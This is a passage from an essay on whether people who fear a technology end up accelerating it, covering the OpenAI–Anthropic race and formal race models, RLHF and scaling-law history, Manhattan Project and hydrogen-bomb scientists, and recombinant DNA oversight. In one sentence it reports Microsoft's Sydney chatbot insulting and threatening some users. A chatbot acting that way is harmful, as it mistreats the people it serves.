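The two companies still respond to each other quickly. In June 2026 they filed a week apart to list their shares. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 22 September, days after both chief executives had called for a slowdown, the companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. Neither model was a major advance in capabilities, so they were competing mostly on price. But the companies are close enough for each to fear falling behind. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, based on recent sales.

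Defenders of Anthropic can reply that OpenAI would have been racing Google anyway, and that a careful rival gives the others something to copy. There is some evidence of copying. On 30 November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. But proposing principles costs much less than cutting prices, so this is weak evidence that the companies compete as hard on caution as on products.

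### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how extra competitors can make AI more dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

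A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

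s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill; µ = 1, e = 1 | Nobody knows any team's skill; µ = 1, e = 0.5 | Each team knows its own skill; µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 4.7% |
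| 3 | 67% | 33% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 4.0% |

Adding a team can leave the risk unchanged or even lower it. If skill matters enough compared with cutting corners (µ is at least e × n), every team chooses complete safety and another competitor adds no danger. In the last column, where each team knows its own skill, only the less skilled teams cut corners, and a third team lowers the risk by making an unskilled winner less likely. But more rivals also lead more teams to cut corners, and with six teams the risk is 6.4%, higher than with two.

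In the model, if two teams are racing and the risk is 50%, a safety-minded third team reduces the danger only if it also brings enmity below about two-thirds. Anthropic seems unlikely to have made the race friendlier. Its founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, described the relationship between the two companies' chief executives to Reuters as "all-out war".

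The teams in this model choose their precautions once and never respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, but when it is high enough, even firms that care only about profit hold back, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Even in the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, as a new company usually has to. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms that trust each other too little never stop, even when both would prefer to stop.

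*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to develop AI. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A limit on research that applied to all three would stretch this to 69 months. Each company races harder when it has more competitors, and if only one adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and chose other inputs to fit it, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

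### Talent

People worried about AI risk have also done some of the most important capabilities work. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and size. Ten times as much computing power cut the model's prediction error by about 11%. Companies could use these results to estimate how much a larger model would improve before they paid to train it. That May, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-law paper, and five co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

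Losing these authors might have mattered less if the main ideas had come from elsewhere. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI first trained one to generate text in this way. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post points out that neither advance had anything to do with alignment. But someone also had to decide that much larger models were worth paying for and then make them work, and people worried about AI did a lot of that at OpenAI.

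Rogero rejects the argument that a worried engineer can safely take such a job because a replacement would do it equally well. He wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his being no better at it than the replacement.

### Safety research that improves the product

In 2015, Christiano started writing about what became reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a way to make AI do what people want. Many researchers at the time thought human judgements would be too expensive to train AI on. He joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to try the method with simulated judgements, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people.

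The method has three steps. People compare two of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each output a score, r, that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the original model to produce outputs that score highly. In one of the first experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, although nobody had written a definition of a good backflip.

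Geoffrey Irving led the first project to apply the method to language models, which OpenAI finished in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team improved the method, and Ryan Lowe led the work to turn it into a product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

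Christiano (2023) still thought the work had been worthwhile. He argued that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could find out how it fails or build better ones, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. He thought the method had added little to companies' income so far, because they could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers. He made what he called a wild guess that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by days. He saw a stronger case against worried people who helped train the underlying language models.

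Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as another $10 billion of investment, and that human feedback accounted for at least half of its impact. Christiano found the figure much more reasonable once he realised that Habryka was assuming $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year. He then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. If half of Habryka's delay is due to human feedback, the method brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks.

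They also disagreed about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without training it on human feedback. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, because Microsoft had reportedly trained Sydney without the method. Another commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without it, so Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly.

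One commenter argued to Christiano that his work achieved nothing if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters even if it was going to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but a researcher who takes full credit for the benefits of the method's early arrival can't dismiss the harm by saying the method was coming anyway.

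### Legitimacy

Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety training, thinks safety staff are useful to a company even if they achieve nothing. The company can point to them when it recruits idealistic engineers or argues against stricter rules. Ellen would prefer the companies to admit that they are scaling up recklessly and that their safety work only patches over the problems. He also criticised 80,000 Hours' job board for not warning applicants about these companies' record.

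The effect on recruitment is plausible, since Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The effect on regulators is harder to show. One possible example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk but won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. Such an agreement is more credible when the companies employ respected safety researchers, and it may make a speed limit seem less urgent. But nobody has shown that the government would otherwise have imposed one. Axios reported that month that the US Treasury's own reason for not doing so was that "the Chinese won't pause".

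Some companies also ask for more regulation than a reassured government would impose. In June Amodei called for binding rules that would require frontier models to pass technical testing, as aircraft must. His company could still have drafted weaker rules than its critics want, but a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for tests that its own models might fail.

Someone replied to Ellen that capabilities researchers will take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with somebody who is worried, and that only employees can blow the whistle. Ellen agreed that this could make the safety jobs worthwhile, but asked when these employees would act if they weren't already doing so. Rogero is doubtful too, because he expects companies to keep their most alarming information among senior staff, and thinks that a whistleblower gets only one chance and may wait too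 long for clear proof.

### Publicity

If Serazio is right that extinction warnings work as advertising, they may also speed up AI development by attracting customers and investors. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that looks very weak today, because people might misuse it. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release, and this coverage gave OpenAI better publicity than most product launches get.

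Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to list its shares. Three days later the company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Quartz wrote that an essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI "reads as a positioning statement". Amodei's fears are older than the company, but a warning can attract money just as well when it is sincere.

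Warnings about superintelligence can also attract people who want to build AI. Altman and Musk were both publicly worried before they started OpenAI, so these warnings may have sped AI up more by leading people to found companies than by impressing customers. Customers don't always seem impressed. InfoQ found a user commenting under Amodei's announcement of the November delay who hoped Google would crush both companies and wrote that their leaders had a god complex.

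The warnings also bring in safety researchers and put pressure on governments, which counts in their favour. Separating the effects would require knowing what investors, recruits and officials would have done if the companies had kept quiet, and no good estimate of that exists.

### Would the advances have come anyway?

Defenders of the worried researchers' record usually say that others were close behind. One way to check this is to find the nearest comparable work outside the company.

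| Advance by OpenAI | Nearest comparable work | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | Baidu study, December 2017 | Two years earlier |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Similarly large models from Huawei and AI21 Labs, April and August 2021 | 11 to 15 months later |
| ChatGPT, as a chatbot trained on human feedback, November 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow, September 2022 | Two months earlier |
| ChatGPT, as a public product, November 2022 | Google's Bard, March 2023 | Less than four months later |

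These gaps don't directly measure how much sooner the advances arrived. Huawei and AI21 Labs had GPT-3 to imitate, and without it they might have taken much longer. Sparrow is weak evidence that someone else would have trained a chatbot on human feedback, because one of its senior authors, Irving, had led OpenAI's first project to train language models that way, and the same small group of safety researchers was behind both projects. Bard is better evidence, because Google had built chatbots before ChatGPT and had chosen not to release them.

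GPT-3 therefore probably arrived about a year early, and ChatGPT a few months early. This doesn't mean AGI will arrive a year early, because it also depends on other things, such as how fast factories can make chips. But if only a tenth of that year carries over to AGI, it will arrive about five weeks sooner. That would nearly cancel out the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, even if that delay pushed AGI back by the full six weeks.

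Christiano estimates that his own work brought AGI forward by a few days. If 50 worried researchers each brought it forward by three days, together they would have brought it forward by five months.

In 2022 Scott Alexander set out the case for keeping the AI companies as allies, because the leading ones took the danger seriously and a fight with them might give the lead to companies that didn't. The following year he described the critics' reply that no company's lead had lasted. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and several companies had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so in the critics' view the attempts to put careful people in the lead had mostly sped everyone up.

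Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, questions whether the advances were inevitable. In a December 2022 essay she pointed out that people have held back from many valuable technologies, including human cloning. She also argued that racing makes no sense for someone who expects the winner to die along with everyone else. *Racing to Ruin* partly supports her view. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as its rival does too, and the problem is trusting the rival to stop. Amodei and DeepMind's Hassabis both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did.

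### Whether earlier progress is safer

Christiano also doubts that faster progress in those years did much harm. If developers delay an advance while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, spare computing power, known as an overhang, builds up, and AI can then improve very suddenly when somebody uses it. He would rather AI became transformative when a training run already cost $10 billion than when it cost $1 billion. If nobody could spend more than $100 billion, spending could still grow a hundredfold from $1 billion but only tenfold from $10 billion.

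This argument works best if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do. But ChatGPT's success led companies to order far more chips, and manufacturers built factories to supply them, so early progress led to much more computing power even as it used up some of the overhang.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months regardless, so the overhang does exist. A company that halves the share of its computing power used for capabilities research, from 50% to 25%, takes 22 months instead of 18. Going slower still reduces the danger, because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. The chance of catastrophe is 75% when three companies race and 4% under the common limit. If safety researchers learned nothing, slower development could increase the danger, since people would live with risky models for longer.

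The harm the worried researchers did therefore depends on how useful the lost time would have been. Christiano thinks most good safety work will happen once AI systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real problems. On that view, a month lost in 2020 matters much less than a month lost in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic are racing with far more capable models.

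## Émigré physicists and the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of people building a technology out of fear. Refugees from Nazi Europe helped to start both the British and the American projects because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. People worried about AI have looked to these physicists for lessons. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, part of a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2014) questioned Wellerstein, a historian, about the physicist Leo Szilard. Many of the physicists' letters and memos from before and during the bomb's development survive, so the case offers a kind of evidence that AI companies do not.

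### Szilard tries secrecy first

Szilard was a Hungarian who had escaped to England from the Nazi persecution of Jews. In 1933 he began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei, and realised that a chain reaction might do it. If a neutron hitting a nucleus made it emit two more neutrons, those could hit two more nuclei, and so on. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) says he feared the consequences from the start. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy had no place in science.

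In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that researchers had split the uranium nucleus. Whether this could start a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. If each split caused two more, about 80 doublings would split a kilogram of uranium. Enrico Fermi, who had fled Italy because its race laws affected his wife, was working on the problem at Columbia University. When Szilard asked him to keep the work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

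In March both men found that splitting uranium did release neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to withhold the results, and Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and on 22 April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart found that the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

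This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one team could defeat a plan that most of the others had accepted. If ten laboratories each had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten did. But Joliot's team had sensible reasons to publish. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community.

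Secrecy worked better a year later. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors, and Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

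By then Szilard was also trying to start a bomb project. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein had prepared a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic weapons. Fear had led Szilard to try to limit the technology for years before it led him to promote it, and he went on doing both. His case shows that fear can push people towards restraint as well as towards building.

The Einstein letter also achieved less than its fame suggests. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, Roosevelt set up a committee, where an army officer offered $6,000 for graphite and made clear he thought the émigrés wanted money for their own research. In April 1940 the committee was still leaving almost everything to the physicists, and the stronger push came from Britain.

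### Why refugees worked on the bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. Their professor, Mark Oliphant, was helping to develop radar, but Roff (2019) notes in *Making the Jitterbug Work* that neither refugee had clearance for that work. They could still work on uranium, which few people then considered important to the war.

In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a memorandum explaining that a uranium bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They thought that less than a kilogram of the right kind of uranium would sustain the explosion. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so their mistake made the bomb look much easier to build than it was. They warned that radioactivity would kill many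 civilians, which might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use. But if Germany had one, the only effective defence they saw was the threat to reply in kind, so they urged Britain to start work on one at once.

The British government set up a committee to study the idea and kept the two refugees off it, though its chairman made them consultants. According to the University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls*, officials stopped them from seeing their own memorandum again because it was now top secret. In 1941 the committee's report persuaded Roosevelt to expand the American effort.

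Being refugees gave Frisch and Peierls strong reasons to fear Hitler, and it also kept them out of radar research. Their British colleagues presumably feared a Nazi victory too, but many of them were busy with other secret work. Fear can explain why both British and refugee physicists wanted to help in the war, but it doesn't explain nearly as well why Frisch and Peierls worked on uranium.

Figures for the émigré share of senior jobs are incomplete. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had 17 Nobel laureates as staff or consultants during the war. More than half came from abroad, according to *Looks can be deceiving* (Gibson, 2022), but that count includes British scientists and others who were not refugees. About two-thirds of the theoretical division's leaders were Jewish, but some of them, such as Richard Feynman, were born in America. At least half of the Jewish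 physicists at Los Alamos had come to America to escape religious oppression.

These shares are high, but calculating a selection ratio also requires the émigré share of all the physicists who could have done the work. HistoryNet reports that more than 100 physicists had fled Europe for the United States, and many of them already knew nuclear physics. Recruiters who cared only about ability would still have hired many refugees.

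### When Germany stopped being a threat

Fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in the middle of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that June that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs the following year. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, thinks Compton's fear was genuine but notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work. The warnings also helped Compton argue for speeding up his programme. At about the same time, Germany was deciding not to prioritise its own.

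By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German effort was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied that he could not safely accept this until someone had explained away all the evidence to the contrary. In November 1944 the scientist leading a search of captured German sites concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring. The project's leaders had sped up the work because of a guess about Germany, but they wanted near certainty before they would stop worrying about it.

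Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which military planners favoured using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. They thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from the bomb if it failed to explode. By then, scientists who had joined the project to deter Hitler were helping to make a weapon for use against a country that had no bomb and little prospect of making one.

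According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. He stayed for another nine months, partly because he could not rule out that Germany would find a shortcut. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Most of it was invented, but they made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving and to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

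Rotblat asked himself why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they argued about how to use the bomb. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but thought that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat added that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Feynman's explanation, which he gave to the BBC shortly before he died, was that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

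Rotblat published his account forty years later, and he was reporting the motives of people whose choice he disagreed with. But few of these reasons flatter the people who gave them, which makes them easier to believe. Many of these scientists had joined because they feared Germany, and by 1944 they had other reasons to stay. A worried AI researcher who plans to leave once the original reason for joining no longer applies will probably find other reasons to stay too.

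### Trying to restrain the use of the bomb

The scientists who stayed could at least try to influence what the government did with the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss international control with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. Churchill angrily refused, and Roosevelt sided with him. In the spring of 1945 Szilard wrote a memo for Roosevelt on the dangers that atomic bombs would pose after the war. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April without opening the letter. Szilard then took his memo to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

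Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee James Franck, sent the government a report on 11 June 1945. They advised against a surprise attack on Japan because it would lose America public support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement to control nuclear weapons harder to reach. Instead they proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A government committee had already recommended on 1 June that America use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. The committee's four scientific advisers were Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. Days after receiving the Franck Report, they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

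Szilard next tried to show that many scientists objected. The first version of his petition, which opposed any use of the bomb in the current war, got 59 signatures in Chicago. He softened it to gain more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after seeing detailed terms. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard and the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner, but at least 20 were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles.

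Compton had the Chicago scientists polled that month. A memo by Daniels (1945) in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* lists the choices of the 150 who voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff he asked.

| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
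| Demonstrate it in America to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says that over 80% of the Chicago scientists polled favoured a demonstration, and the three demonstration options together got 83% of the votes. But a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping the bomb on a military target, and the two most popular options both allowed full use later. Most of the scientists wanted to give Japan a warning or another chance to surrender, but only 19 of the 150 who voted (13%) chose an option that ruled out military use.

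Groves delayed the petition until the bombs were ready, and Truman may never have seen it. The government kept it secret until the early 1960s. The archives contain lists that sort the petition's signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate.

The scientists had helped create the weapon but had almost no say over it. The four with the best access to the government advised using it immediately, while those who urged restraint mostly had to go through Compton or Groves, who disagreed with them. Worried staff at an AI company can talk to their managers more freely, and to the press if they are willing to risk their jobs. But they too may have less influence than colleagues who support the company's plans.

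### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later, some scientists were in a stronger position to object. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times more powerful than existing atomic bombs. The government consulted the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. All eight members present opposed the plan, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

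Six of the committee's members wrote that nobody should ever produce a hydrogen bomb, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to develop it. They argued that a country that broke the pledge would have to test its bomb, and that others would probably detect the test. The committee still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and in the same report it asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for greater efforts to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

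Truman approved the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had one. An article in the New York Review of Books found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever hesitated to build their own. York, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. Both findings can be true, because the committee had argued that America would be safe even if the Soviet Union went ahead.

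The scientists' objections were not very stable. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it late in 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in 1949. Teller was much more consistent. In 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. Altman made the same argument about AI seventy years later.

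Hans Bethe, a German refugee who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, turned down Teller's request to join the hydrogen bomb project. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists called on America to promise never to use the bomb first. He said then that the only reason to develop it was that the Soviet Union might do so and force America to surrender. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, Bethe recalls defending the advisory committee's view on a visit to Los Alamos that April and meeting "almost universal hostility". Many of the wartime scientists had left in 1946, so his audience was largely people who had stayed in weapons work, returned to it or joined since.

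In 1950 calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that the design Teller had been promoting would probably not work. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a much better one. The advisory committee accepted it at once, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that its members would never have opposed the bomb if someone had proposed this design in 1949. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the statement by six members that nobody should ever produce such a weapon. If Oppenheimer was right, their moral objections had depended partly on doubts about whether the bomb would work.

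Bethe went back too. He was at Los Alamos in early 1952, when its scientists solved serious problems with the new design, which they tested successfully that November. He later told an interviewer that the Korean War had changed his mind, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament from the inside. He also said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. AI researchers today give the same reasons, which are fear of a rival, replaceability and the hope of restraining the project.

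### Influence after the war

The scientists had more success when they addressed the public. In 1945 and 1946 many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy, and Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and published the report there in May 1946. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. Bethe later argued for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

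Working on the bomb gave these people expertise and a claim to be heard, which supports the case for joining. But people could speak out without staying in weapons work, or without ever joining it. Rotblat had that authority even though he left early, and the chemist Linus Pauling campaigned against nuclear weapons without having worked on them. Oppenheimer was closest to power, but his position was not secure. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission declared him a security risk, after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

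### How far the parallel with AI holds

Most of the refugees feared a German bomb, and an American one was a plausible defence because it could deter Germany. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google, but a second AI that nobody can control would not deter the first. The physicists briefly faced a possible danger that deterrence could not prevent, when Teller's first rough calculations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. More realistic calculations had ruled this out by the time Oppenheimer held a conference in the summer of 1942. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether a superintelligence would be safe.

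The physicists also worked for a government at war. Military secrecy stopped most of them from discussing the project in public, and they couldn't move to a more careful competitor, as researchers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic hope to do. But they could hope to learn for certain that the danger had passed, because Germany would eventually either have a bomb or lose the war. A company that builds AI because it fears less responsible rivals may never learn that, since new rivals can always appear.

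Los Alamos had no product to sell and gave its scientists no shares, yet nearly everyone there stayed after the German threat had gone. Removing the financial incentive at AI companies might therefore change less than the companies' critics expect.

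## Biosecurity researchers and dangerous pathogens

Biologists who fear their own experiments have usually been freer to stop than the physicists at Los Alamos were, because no army was waiting for the results, and sometimes they have stopped. At other times, fear of a disease or an enemy has led many more laboratories to handle the organisms people feared.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to use a common gut bacterium to copy genes from a tumour virus. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, an instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz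 told him she would not continue.

Mertz already had misgivings about genetic engineering when she began, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. She took the project partly because it might help cancer research, and partly because she thought it was still a long way from changing people's genes. Her worries were not why she joined, but they contributed to her leaving for England after her doctorate to do other research. She had given up her own cloning experiment over safety, but in 1973 John Morrow, another student in the same laboratory, worked with two Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to copy animal genes in bacteria.

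Morrow's experiment alarmed many more scientists. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers, including Cohen and Boyer, asked their colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. Most were molecular biologists, though *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that legal experts, physicians and journalists also took part. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that technical questions dominated and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. He also says the scientists didn't start setting guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

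The meeting ended the pause for most experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest permitted work needed airlocks and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They deferred a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They also expected to relax the rules, writing that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as scientists learned more about the risks.

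The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in June 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. By then scientists had done a great deal of this work without a known outbreak, so relaxing the rules was probably right. But some people who wanted looser rules also had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

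Scientific interest clearly came before worry. The pause lasted about seven months and affected only some experiments, so researchers lost little by it. The rules that followed have lasted much longer, because NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also stopped some work at Harvard and MIT for several months and then passed its own regulations. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the much-revised 1976 guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

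### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The government responded by paying for far more research on anthrax and other potential weapons. Annual biodefence spending at NIH's infectious-disease institute rose from about $50 million in 2001 to about $1.6 billion a few years later.

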